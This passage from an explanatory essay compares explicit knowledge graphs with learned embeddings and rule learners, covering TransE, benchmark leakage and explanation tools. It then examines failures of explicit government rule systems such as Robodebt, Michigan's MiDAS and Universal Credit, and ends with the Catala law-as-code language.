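Industrial knowledge graphs are also very large. In a joint 2019 article, engineers from Google, Microsoft and three other companies reported that Google's graph had roughly 70 billion assertions about a billion entities and Microsoft's had about 55 billion facts. That is too many to enter by hand, so companies combine bought or copied databases with facts that programs extract from web pages.

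The best-known public account of the extraction describes Knowledge Vault, a research system that a group at Google presented in 2014. Its programs extracted triples from the text, tables and layout of web pages, and from the labels that site owners add for search engines. A further program estimated the probability that each triple was true, partly from how many sites contained it and how confident the extracting programs were. The group combined this with a second estimate, which did not use the web pages and was based on Freebase, a public knowledge graph that Google then owned. For example, two people who have a child together are more likely to be married, so the system could assign a higher probability to an uncertain claim that they are. Part of this second estimate relied on embeddings (learned lists of numbers).

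Knowledge Vault produced about 1.6 billion candidate facts and gave about 271 million of them a probability of at least 0.9. If those probabilities were accurate, up to 27 million of the 271 million could be false, with no way to tell which ones. A probability is still more informative than a Wikidata statement, which comes with no estimate of whether it is true. But a Wikidata editor can follow a reference to its source, whereas finding out why Knowledge Vault gave a fact 0.93 requires understanding several trained programs.

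The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the system's training data. Nobody could label hundreds of millions of triples by hand, so the group labeled them by comparing them with Freebase. If Freebase had a value for a person's nationality, they counted any other value as false, and if it had none, they left the triple out. If Freebase had listed Messi only as Argentine, a program that correctly read that he was also Spanish would have been marked wrong, as would a program that found the right date where Freebase had a wrong one.

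Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because fifty websites may all have copied a false date from one biography. Counting each web domain once helps, but it doesn't detect copying between domains. A system that waited for several sources to agree would not have announced Stan Lee's death after a single edit, but it would also report real deaths later. A company has to choose how long to wait, and users have no way of knowing what it chose.

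Shops also have to check their product information, since much of it comes from sellers. In 2020 Amazon researchers described AutoKnow, a system that collects product facts automatically and includes a step that removes values that don't fit the product. This step serves roughly the same purpose as Wikidata's constraints, except that a trained program makes the judgement and nobody outside the company can read or dispute it.

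Outsiders can test such graphs one answer at a time, as the teenager did with Siri. Estimating an error rate requires a random sample of all the facts, including those no customer asks about, and only the company can draw one.

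## What is lost when explicit facts are turned into learned vectors?

Knowledge Vault relied partly on embeddings, the lists of numbers, or vectors, that a program learns for a graph's entities and relations. Builders want such vectors mainly because graphs are incomplete. In 2013 Freebase had about 1.2 billion triples and 80 million entities, or about 15 triples per entity, and many true facts about those entities were missing. An inference engine can add only what follows from the stored assertions. A program that learns vectors has too few numbers to record every fact separately, so it tends to give similar vectors to entities with similar facts. It can then guess facts that nobody entered, a task researchers call link prediction.

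### Facts as positions

In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed TransE, a simple method that many later ones extend. It treats a relation as a movement. If a triple is true, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the object's vector. The vectors had 50 numbers each in the main experiment, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose a program has learned these positions:

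| Capital | Position | Country | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 4) | France | (3, 5) |
| Rome | (2, 1) | Italy | (4, 2) |
| Cairo | (0, 7) | Egypt | (2, 8) |
| Tokyo | (4, 9) | Japan | (6, 10) |

Each country lies about two steps to the right of its capital and one step up, so the vector for "capital of" is (2, 1). Nobody has entered the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru, but the program has used other facts to place Lima at (5, 3), Peru at (7.1, 4.2) and Bolivia at (6.4, 3.6). Lima plus "capital of" is (7, 4). Peru is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 from that point and Bolivia is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 from it, so the program ranks Peru first.

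Training starts from random vectors. For each stored triple, the program makes a corrupted copy by replacing the subject or the object with a random entity, as in "Paris, capital of, Egypt". The true triple has to fit better than the copy by a set margin, and the penalty for falling short is

max(0, margin + miss of the true triple − miss of the corrupted triple).

If the margin is 1, the true triple misses by 0.6 and the corrupted one by 1.2, the penalty is 0.4. The program shifts the vectors involved slightly to reduce it and moves on, passing through the whole graph up to 1,000 times. (It also keeps rescaling the entity vectors to length 1, which the example ignores. Otherwise it could meet the margin just by making all the numbers bigger.)

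Bordes and colleagues tested TransE on FB15k, an extract from Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. The model had about 815,000 parameters for 483,142 training triples, fewer than two per triple, and did not retain them all. On a sample of 50,000 of those triples, it ranked the right entity in its top ten only 42.7 per cent of the time. Some of these misses may not be real errors, because other true answers can fill the top ten. Still, the vectors could not replace the stored graph.

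TransE's formula limits what its vectors can express. "Married to" holds in both directions, so if r is the vector for that relation, Ann + r ≈ Bob and Bob + r ≈ Ann. Adding the two gives 2r ≈ 0, so TransE has to put spouses in almost the same place. A relation that links one subject to many objects crowds those objects around one point. For such relations, TransE ranked the right object in its top ten 19.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for relations in which many subjects share one object.

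Later models remove some of these limits but are usually harder to follow. TransH lets an entity have a different representation in each relation, and TransR moves entities into a separate space for each relation. RotatE uses rotation where TransE uses addition. DistMult multiplies the vectors for the two entities and the relation together, number by number, and adds up the products. Because order doesn't matter in multiplication, it gives "Paris, capital of, France" and "France, capital of, Paris" the same score. ComplEx corrects this by using complex numbers, and ConvE passes the vectors through a neural network. A patient person can check a TransE prediction by adding two lists of 50 numbers, but couldn't check a ConvE prediction by hand in reasonable time.

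### Deleting one wrong triple

Suppose someone enters the triple "Sydney, capital of, Australia" into a stored graph. A user who asks for Australia's capital and gets Sydney can find the triple, follow its reference if it has one, and delete the triple. This immediately removes the wrong answer and changes nothing else except conclusions that depended on that triple.

The same triple affects TransE in a different place. If Sydney is at (11, 7) and Australia at (8, 8), the step from one to the other is (−3, 1). If the cities and countries stay where they are, the vector that fits all five steps with the smallest squared error is their average. Four steps of (2, 1) and one of (−3, 1) average to (1, 1). Lima plus "capital of" is now (6, 4), which is 1.3 from Peru and 0.8 from Bolivia. The mistake about Sydney therefore makes the program answer that Lima is the capital of Bolivia.

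Someone who investigates the answer about Lima finds the vectors (5, 3), (1, 1) and (6.4, 3.6). None of them is true or false, and Sydney does not appear in any of them. Even if the investigator guesses which triple is responsible and deletes it from the training data, the vectors stay the same until the model is retrained. Retraining can change any vector, including those that produced correct answers.

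The example exaggerates the damage because it has only five capitals. With 200 correct ones and the same mistake, the average is about (1.975, 1), and Lima still goes with Peru. Vectors are better than stored triples in this respect, since a wrong stored triple gives a wrong answer every time it is looked up, while a single wrong training triple may do no noticeable harm. But if an import from a bad database added fifty mistakes like the one about Sydney, the average would be (1, 1) again, and the error would again appear in answers unrelated to its source.

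Turning facts into vectors also makes a system's answers harder to predict. People can often guess roughly what TransE will answer, because its vectors reflect real similarities. Asked who influenced J. K. Rowling, it listed J. R. R. Tolkien and C. S. Lewis among others. But when asked which positions the Costa Rican football team has, it listed forward, defender, midfielder and goalkeeper, followed by the baseball positions pitcher, infielder and outfielder. Someone who had read every triple about Costa Rica would have had no reason to expect the baseball positions, which presumably appeared because the model had placed the positions of different sports near one another.

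An auditor can check a stored graph by comparing a random sample of its triples with their sources. A model trained on FB15k assigns a score to every combination of subject, relation and object, about 300 billion possible triples, and the triples it predicts have no sources. The auditor can only check these predictions one at a time, by looking for independent evidence.

Builders can limit the problem by treating predictions as suggestions. *Anytime bottom-up rule learning for large-scale knowledge graph completion* by Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2023) says that in a real setting a human expert might check the top of the ranked list before adding anything to the graph. An accepted prediction becomes an ordinary triple, which people can read and delete. But if nobody records that it began as a guess, later editors will assume somebody looked it up, and the next model will train on it.

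### Scores that rewarded copying

To test a model, researchers hide some of a graph's triples and have the model rank every entity as the possible missing subject or object. A common measure, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), scores each question as 1 divided by the position of the right answer and averages the results. A right answer in first place scores 1, in second 0.5 and in tenth 0.1. Scores on FB15k and on WN18, an extract from the English dictionary database WordNet, rose quickly in the years after TransE.

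Many of the test facts that models had to predict were also in the training data in reverse. Freebase stored facts in both directions, so one triple listed James Ivory as the director of *A Room with a View* and another listed the film as one of his. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found reversed copies in the training set for 41,529 of FB15k's 59,071 test triples, about 70 per cent, and for 4,658 of WN18's 5,000.

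Akrami and colleagues then wrote a program that finds pairs of relations that share most of their entity pairs and answers questions about one relation by reversing the other. It put the right answer first for 71.6 per cent of the questions on FB15k, against 73.8 per cent for the best embedding model. On WN18 it scored 96.4 per cent, against 94.6. A reader can understand each rule in a few seconds, and the rules did about as well as embedding models that took years to develop.

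Other researchers had built FB15k-237 and WN18RR, versions of the two test sets without most of the reversed copies. Akrami and colleagues compared the MRR of existing methods on the old and new sets. The last row shows results for AMIE, a program that finds rules rather than vectors.

| Method | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.521 | 0.224 |
| ComplEx | 0.516 | 0.249 | 0.902 | 0.398 |
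| RotatE | 0.791 | 0.337 | 0.950 | 0.476 |
| TuckER | 0.790 | 0.355 | 0.950 | 0.451 |
| AMIE | 0.797 | 0.308 | 0.940 | 0.357 |

ComplEx seemed clearly better than TransE on FB15k but did worse than TransE on FB15k-237. The rule-finding program's scores fell as much as those of the embedding models, so the inflated scores came from the test rather than from embeddings in particular.

The new sets are not perfect replacements. FB15k-237 also excludes every test triple whose two entities were directly linked in the training set. This may discard legitimate clues, such as a person's place of death when the question is where they were born, and make the test harder than real use. WN18RR still has reversed copies for about a third of its test triples, because it kept relations that hold in both directions. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) reports that about 6.7 per cent of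 WN18RR's test facts cannot be predicted sensibly because they include entities that never occur in training. Akrami and colleagues found 142 relations in FB15k that are almost useless as tests, such as one that connects cities with the months in which they have a climate.

Bordes and colleagues had looked for this kind of problem and removed relations that were plainly marked as the reverse of another, but many reversed relations had names of their own and stayed in. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) credits Toutanova and Chen with first reporting the leak in 2015, and suggests that people kept using the data because nobody had measured how serious it was. Anyone could read the public test sets, including both directions of the same fact, but the leak went unreported for about two years. Each triple looks normal on its own, and a reader has to compare the training and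 test sets to find the problem. The vectors made the leak harder to notice, because a model that has learned to reverse relations contains no line stating that rule.

### Rules instead of vectors

A program can also guess missing triples with rules that people can read. *Anytime Bottom-Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues, 2019) introduced AnyBURL, which takes random walks through a graph and generalises what it finds. For example, if the graph records that Bob speaks Dutch, that he lives in the Netherlands and that people speak Dutch there, AnyBURL can replace the names with variables to get the rule that people speak the language of the country they live in. It then estimates the rule's confidence, which is the share of the rule's predictions that are already in the graph. If the rule predicts a language for each of 1,000 people and the graph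 lists that language for 700 of them, its confidence is 0.7.

To answer a question, AnyBURL finds the rules that suggest each candidate and scores the candidate by the highest confidence among those rules. Suppose the question is Mozart's profession, and one rule is that people who influenced somebody tend to share that person's profession. If the graph has the triples that Mozart influenced Beethoven and that Beethoven was a composer, the rule suggests composer. A reader who doubts the answer can check the rule and those two triples. If an editor deletes a triple because it is wrong, the rule can no longer use it to suggest composer, and no retraining is needed.

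AnyBURL is about as accurate as the better embedding models. In *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026), it reached an MRR of 0.332 on FB15k-237, slightly below RotatE and TuckER in the table above, and 0.496 on WN18RR, higher than both. The figures come from separate studies, so small differences mean little. Meilicke and colleagues report that a later version beat the embedding methods on the two largest of their four graphs, one of them a Freebase extract with more than 300 million triples, but they developed AnyBURL themselves.

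Learned rules can be hard to read because they can far outnumber the facts they were learned from. According to Eiter and colleagues' figures, an hour of AnyBURL on FB15k-237 produced about 6 million rules from 272,115 training triples, or about 22 rules per triple. For a tiny graph of relations between 14 countries, with 1,592 training triples, the figures imply about 31 million rules. Eiter and colleagues consider it unrealistic for any expert to review a full set.

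They therefore tried keeping only the best rules. Keeping 1 per cent of the rules for FB15k-237, about 60,000, lowered the MRR from 0.332 to 0.304 with their best selection method. The loss is small, but a reviewer spending a minute on each rule would still need 1,000 hours. With about 5,300 rules, the MRR fell to around 0.26. Short rule sets did much better on WN18RR, where 64 rules reached 0.418, compared with 0.496 for the full set of roughly 70,000. A person could read 64 rules in an afternoon. However, a rule that reverses relations that hold both ways could account for up to a third of that test, so this result reflects WN18RR more than the prospects for short rule sets in general.

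How a reviewer chooses which rules to read also matters a great deal. Favouring rules that had predicted many training triples correctly worked better than keeping the rules with the highest confidence. When Eiter and colleagues kept the 1 per cent of rules with the highest confidence on FB15k-237, the MRR dropped to 0.106. Rules with very high confidence often apply to only a handful of cases, so the rules that seem most trustworthy contribute little to most of the program's answers.

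An individual rule may also be harder to judge than it looks. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) reports that AnyBURL learned that a drug associated with granuloma, a kind of inflamed lump, is also associated with hypertension. A doctor can read this rule in seconds, but it shows only that the two went together in the data and gives no medical reason. MYCIN's tetracycline rule also left out its reason, but a doctor could supply it. The AnyBURL rule may have no medical reason behind it, and a doctor can't tell whether the pattern would continue with new drugs. The same study found AnyBURL about as accurate as DistMult on its biomedical graph. Learning good rules took only a few minutes, but applying them took up to 12 hours on 76 processors.

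Rules are easier to debug than vectors but harder to debug than a stored graph. With millions of rules, several may suggest the same wrong answer. If an editor deletes the rule with the highest confidence, the next one can still produce that answer with slightly lower confidence. Similarly, a conclusion in an ontology can still follow after an editor breaks only one of its justifications.

### Which triples were responsible?

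Other researchers keep the vectors and try to find the training triples behind a particular prediction. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) describes two kinds of explanation that the program Kelpie searches for. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of training facts whose removal, followed by retraining, makes the model drop the prediction. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts that, if added to other entities, would lead the model to make the same prediction about them.

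A necessary explanation resembles a justification, but nobody can prove that it is right. In a monotonic ontology, deleting a line from the only justification always removes the conclusion. With vectors, testing a deletion means removing the triples and training again. That takes too long to do for every candidate set, so the explanation programs estimate what retraining would do.

Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, tested whether programs can find the training triples behind a model's predictions. They trained ComplEx on FB15k-237, picked 50 random test triples that it ranked first, and used several programs to select the training triples supposedly responsible for each prediction. Then they deleted the selected triples, retrained the model and checked the rankings again. With Kelpie, which selected almost four triples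 per prediction, 72 per cent of the predictions stayed in first place. With programs that selected a single triple, between 78 and 96 per cent did.

In most cases, then, the model gave the same answer without the triples that were supposed to explain it. This may not be entirely the programs' fault, because if ten triples each point to the same answer, no set of four is necessary, and a program limited to a few triples can't give a true explanation of the kind Kelpie looks for. The experiment also covered only 50 predictions from one model. Whatever the reason, an editor who wants to remove a wrong prediction would find these programs much less useful than the tools for ontologies.

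Sufficient explanations can also be incomplete. Lonardi and colleagues imagine a graph in which Paris is in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe. The full explanation for "Paris is in Europe" is the chain of three triples. Kelpie copies facts about Paris to other entities, so it can return only triples that contain Paris, and here only the first does. A reader who knows the geography will fill in the rest, but a reader checking a prediction about an unfamiliar protein or drug could not.

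Even a correct explanation of this kind only describes the model. If deleting a triple about two drugs interacting lowers the score for "drug A treats diabetes", the triple influenced the model, but laboratory work is needed to find out whether the interaction has anything to do with diabetes.

### Language models and graphs

Eiter and colleagues name large language models as a more recent way of predicting missing triples. Builders also use these models to write triples from documents and to answer questions with the help of a graph. People can inspect different parts of the process in each of these two uses.

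When a language model turns text into triples, a reviewer can compare each triple with its source passage. Suppose an article mentions that a company runs its Bolivian business from Lima, and the model writes "Lima, capital of, Bolivia". If the program stores a reference to the passage, anyone who doubts the triple can find the sentence that led to it and delete the triple. The reviewer can correct the error without knowing why the model produced that relation. To find facts that the model skipped, though, the reviewer would have to read the documents again.

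To answer a question from a knowledge graph, a program commonly selects triples that seem relevant and adds them to a language model's input, and the model writes the answer. A user can read the selected triples, but if the program selects them by comparing embeddings, the reasons for the selection are no more readable than those behind a TransE prediction. Giving the model the whole graph doesn't solve this, since Eiter and colleagues point to evidence that language models do worse when their input is overloaded, which is one of their reasons for wanting fewer rules.

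The final step is the least certain, because a language model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the triples it is given. If somebody corrects the graph and the answer doesn't change, the model may not be using the graph. A user can test this by deleting a triple and asking the question again, which is much quicker than retraining an embedding model, but the result holds only for that question.

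More of the process stays readable when a language model translates the question into a formal query and an ordinary program runs that query on the stored triples. A person who knows the query language can check the translation, much as researchers at the Cleveland Clinic checked Cyc's readings of their questions. The result then depends only on the query and the graph. However, such a system can't return facts missing from the graph, and filling those gaps was the reason for learning vectors.

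## Why did explicit government rules go wrong for years?

For decades, tax and benefit offices have used ordinary programs that apply written rules to the facts on file about a person. Many of these rules fit in a sentence, yet some of them led to wrong decisions about hundreds of thousands of people. Governments kept using those rules for years after someone pointed out the mistake.

### Spreading a year's wages evenly

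In 2015 Australia began a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who seemed to have declared too little income. By law these payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had only what employers had reported, often one sum for a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program divided the yearly sum by 26, compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight, and asked the person to explain any difference. If the person gave no convincing explanation, the agency demanded repayment.

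Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. Say the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rates were more complicated.) The program spreads the $26,000 he earned evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, or $1,000 each. At that income the benefit would have been only $50, so the program calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to $6,435, although he owes nothing.

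Averaging can give the right total. At these rates, someone who stays on benefits all year and earns $300 and $500 in alternate fortnights loses exactly as much benefit as someone who earns $400 every fortnight, because the benefit falls in a straight line over that range. Averaging goes wrong when people earn nothing in some fortnights, or earn too much in others to be on benefits. Official data analysed by the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford show that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, and that many people were on benefits for only part of a year (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, ANU Reporter).

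Officials had used the same tax data before Robodebt, but only to decide which files to look at more closely. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new scheme planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years and treated the average as sufficient proof of a debt. These figures come from the overview of a public inquiry's report, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the agency. Some who logged on confirmed that the yearly total was right, and nobody warned them that the program would average it. By late January 2017 the agency had based debts on averaging for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process.

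Michigan had already made the same mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to identify fraud and set penalties. A woman might earn $650 a week for six weeks, be laid off, and claim benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer would report $3,900 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $300 a week, so she would appear to have worked and concealed her pay during the seven weeks she earned nothing.

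Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that 93 per cent of those the state reviewed were wrong. Staff had done some of the work in about 28,000 of the cases the computer identified. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that reviewers had looked at 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. Averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals, about 4,900 cases. The error rate was much lower where staff were involved, but they still let through thousands of findings that rested on a false assumption about when people had worked.

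(A figure of 92 per cent also circulates, because appeal bodies upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that came before them. As with the suspicious concepts in SNOMED CT, people who appeal are not a random sample, so this number does not give the overall error rate.)

Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging. In 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement with people it had wrongly accused. The state's unemployment agency announced in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it would replace the computer system.

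### Officials who knew

In late 2014, before Australia's scheme started, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A brief to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that Cabinet approved in March did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would calculate payments the same way as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior manager had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing that proposal.

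By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, began investigating. He reported in April that the program's rules accurately reflected the law. His review is about as close as any of these cases comes to an outside audit of an explicit rule. The Ombudsman had asked for the earlier legal advice and eventually received it, along with a false claim that officials had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The anti-corruption investigators found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. They cleared the other four people the inquiry had referred to them, and recommended no prosecutions because they lacked enough admissible evidence.

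Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had also noticed the fault, and several set debts aside because an average cannot show what someone earned in a given fortnight. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department complied with each one but kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2018 a law firm reached the same conclusion in a draft, but the department never had it finalised. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It settled the next case, brought by a woman named Amato, in November 2019, but this time the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

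The government then refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. Its head advised the government to raise benefit rates instead of setting up a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex. But the evidence she uncovered allowed the claimants to reopen their class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million if the courts approved. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of welfare measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

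### Hours of care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for people with severe disabilities to have help at home with washing, eating and dressing. Nurses used to judge how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that used a questionnaire to put each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. People who sued alleged that this cut their care by 43 per cent on average, according to the summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

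The grouping rules were explicit, but the people affected had no practical way to read them. Once lawsuits forced the state to explain the system, lawyers found several kinds of faults. The contractor's software mishandled cerebral palsy and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. One assessment recorded a person with an amputated foot as having no foot problems. That answer is literally correct, and becomes a mistake only when a rule uses it as a sign that the person needs less help.

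In November 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the cuts. The claimants had argued that the rule was invalid because the state had not given the public proper notice of it, so they did not have to prove that each group's hours were wrong. The state stopped using the system after 2018. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought it, reports that the replacement, a simpler algorithm, found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. The advocates say they had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal, and if so, the state did not need a more readable algorithm to find the problem.

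### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main benefit for people on low incomes, counts the wages each claimant receives within a monthly assessment period that starts on the same date each month.

One example is a mother who receives £900 on the last working day of each month and whose benefit period runs from the 30th to the 29th. In 2019 her October pay arrived on Thursday 31 October, and her November pay arrived on Friday 29 November because the 30th was a Saturday. Both payments fell in the same period, and none fell in the next. A parent with help towards rent could then earn £287 a month before the benefit fell by 63 pence for each further pound. With one payment in each period, she would lose (900 − 287) × 0.63 = £386 of benefit a month, or £772 over two months. With both payments in one period, she loses (1,800 − 287) × 0.63 = £953 in that period and nothing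 in the next. She is £181 worse off because she has used her £287 allowance once instead of twice.

The rule had been coded correctly, and anyone could look up both the rule and the pay dates. The error arises only for certain combinations of payday and claim date, in the months when a weekend moves the payday. According to press reports, it affected tens of thousands of people. Four working single mothers challenged the rule. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that the department was applying the regulations as written, but held that its refusal to make an exception for such cases was irrational. The government changed the regulations that November, seven years after the benefit began, so that officials could move one of the two payments into another period.

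### A harsh rule and a risk score

An explicit rule and a learned program contributed in different ways to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though people often cite it as a case of a discriminatory algorithm.

Dutch parents received money towards childcare and had to pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the tax authority held that a parent who had paid less than the full share, or could not document it, was entitled to nothing for that year. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and a parent paid €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. The authority would demand all €8,000 back over a €200 shortfall. The rule was easy to understand, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

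The learned part was a program that, from 2013, scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, so that officials could check the high-scoring ones. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The program influenced whom officials checked, and the all-or-nothing rule determined what happened to those parents. Without the score, the harm would have been distributed differently, but any parent whom officials checked and who had a small shortfall would still have lost everything. A parliamentary committee reported on the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It had promised each victim at least €30,000.

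Complicated rules can also influence a learned score indirectly. France's family benefits agency trained a score to predict overpayments. According to *CAF*, by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, overpayments are concentrated among recipients of minimum benefits and single parents, partly because the rules for their benefits are so complex. The score can therefore select people for investigation because their rules are easy to get wrong. The agency flags more than 100,000 people for these investigations each year, and nearly seven in ten are chosen because of a high score, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*. The journalists obtained the source code of older versions only after a legal request.

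### Which faults could a reader have found?

| Kind of failure | Cases | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was false or unlawful | Averaged wages in Australia and Michigan | Comparing the rule with the law, or its results with payslips |
| The program did not do what its designers meant | Cerebral palsy in Arkansas | Running the program on people whose correct result is known |
| A reasonable rule met cases its authors had not foreseen | Two paydays in one month | Thinking of unusual people and calendars |
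| Officials knew of the fault and carried on | Robodebt, and Arkansas's second system | Courts, journalists and the people harmed |

Several cases belong in more than one row. Robodebt's software also sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it counted the same wages twice because it failed to match employers' names. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that Michigan's system had a fault in importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. Someone who read only the rules on averaging would not have seen either fault.

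The averaging rule was easy to read, and anyone with some knowledge of the law could easily see that it was wrong. Terry Dwyer, once a senior adviser on income security in the prime minister's department, wrote in a reader comment on an article in The Conversation that less than 15 minutes with the legislation would show the error, since entitlement is decided by the fortnight. Another reader replied that Australia calculates a different payment, Family Tax Benefit, over the whole year. Someone who remembered that payment could have read the averaging rule and found nothing odd. The rule was wrong because it conflicted with one particular Act, so reading the rule alone would not reveal the error.

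This makes the government cases weaker evidence against readable rules than they first appear. Lawyers passed the audit test on Robodebt in 2014 with no special tools, and the scheme went ahead because officials hid or disregarded the lawyers' findings. The payday rule in Universal Credit is better evidence of a limit to readability, because everyone could read it and it gave the expected result for most people in most months.

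### What a rule is worth in court

Supporters of explicit systems can point out that judges were at least able to rule on these cases. The objection to Robodebt is simply that a yearly total does not show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. A court could decide this without expert witnesses on machine learning, and its answer applied to every debt based on averaging alone. If a neural network had estimated each person's income from thousands of features, each claimant would probably have had to dispute their own estimate, and the department could have replied that its model was accurate on average.

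However, the argument depends on disclosure. The debt notices from Australia's Robodebt did not explain how the agency had calculated the debt, so even people who suspected a mistake could not say what it was. The Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found Michigan had not properly notified people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Robodebt also moved the burden of proof to claimants, who had to find payslips that could be five or more years old, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

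Explicit rules were not always corrected quickly either. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the Federal Court's declaration, and the Dutch court repeatedly approved a clear rule. Judges decide whether a rule is lawful, and a cruel or careless rule can be lawful for a long time. Still, in all these countries the explicit rule eventually gave claimants something specific to challenge, and one successful case could change the outcome for people who had never sued.

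### Writing the law as code

If lawyers and programmers worked on the same text, some of these faults might come to light before a system went live. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed the programming language Catala with the help of lawyers to make this possible (*Catala*, 2021). In the French administrations they studied, the legal department describes the law in ordinary language and programmers turn the description into code, often without looking at the law itself. In Catala, each piece of code appears next to the paragraph of law it implements, so a lawyer can compare the two. Governments elsewhere have tried similar methods. New Zealand started a programme in 2018, and New South Wales published its first regulation as code in 2020, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

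Legislation usually states a general rule and scatters the exceptions over later paragraphs, and Catala keeps this structure. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) illustrates it with an invented tax. The general rate is 20 per cent, but households with an income of at most $10,000 pay 10 per cent, and households with three or more children pay 15 per cent. A family with three children and an income below $10,000 satisfies both exceptions. A production-rule engine would pick one by its firing policy, possibly without anyone noticing. Catala instead reports a conflict that a lawyer has to resolve.

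Goutagny and colleagues wrote a program that automatically finds cases like the poor family with three children, which somebody would otherwise have to think of. It starts with any household, such as one with $50,000 and no children, and runs the code. It records the conditions that determined the result, here that the income was above $10,000 and that there were fewer than three children. Then it reverses one condition and uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, to find a household that fits. That gives a family with $50,000 and three children. By trying each combination of conditions, it reaches the conflict after a few runs. The program also chooses round sums of money where it can, so that a lawyer can redo the calculation by hand.

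French housing benefit was the largest test. More than 5.5 million people receive it, and Merigoux (2022) counts six methods of calculation and 80 pages of official figures and formulas. The Catala version has 19,655 lines, including the text of the law. In 6 hours and 37 minutes, the program generated 186,390 test cases and found one conflict. People who share a bedroom with flatmates fall under both the provisions for sharing a flat and those for renting a single room. Merigoux had already found this conflict while writing the code by hand. He had asked the responsible offices about it, but they thought the case unlikely to arise and gave no ruling.

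Turning the law into code also exposed a fault in the French government's online simulator for family benefits. Merigoux and colleagues coded these benefits, which rest on 27 articles of law, and found no differences between their results and the simulator's. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they read its published source code, 365 lines of Python. They found that it overlooked an exception to the income cap for families with one child in the overseas territories, and the simulator's developers corrected this. The source code of the program that pays out housing benefit is not public, so *Rules, Computation and Politics* uses a replica built for the study to examine the choices the program's developers might have made. The paper also reports that nobody in the administration has an overview of a whole area of the law.

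Even a phrase as plain as "18 years after birth" can require a programmer to choose between two dates. A child born on 29 February 2008 turns 18 in 2026, which has no 29 February, so a benefit might end on 28 February or 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an addition to Catala that extracts date calculations and checks whether rounding to the earlier or later date could change the result.

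### How well can lawyers check the code?

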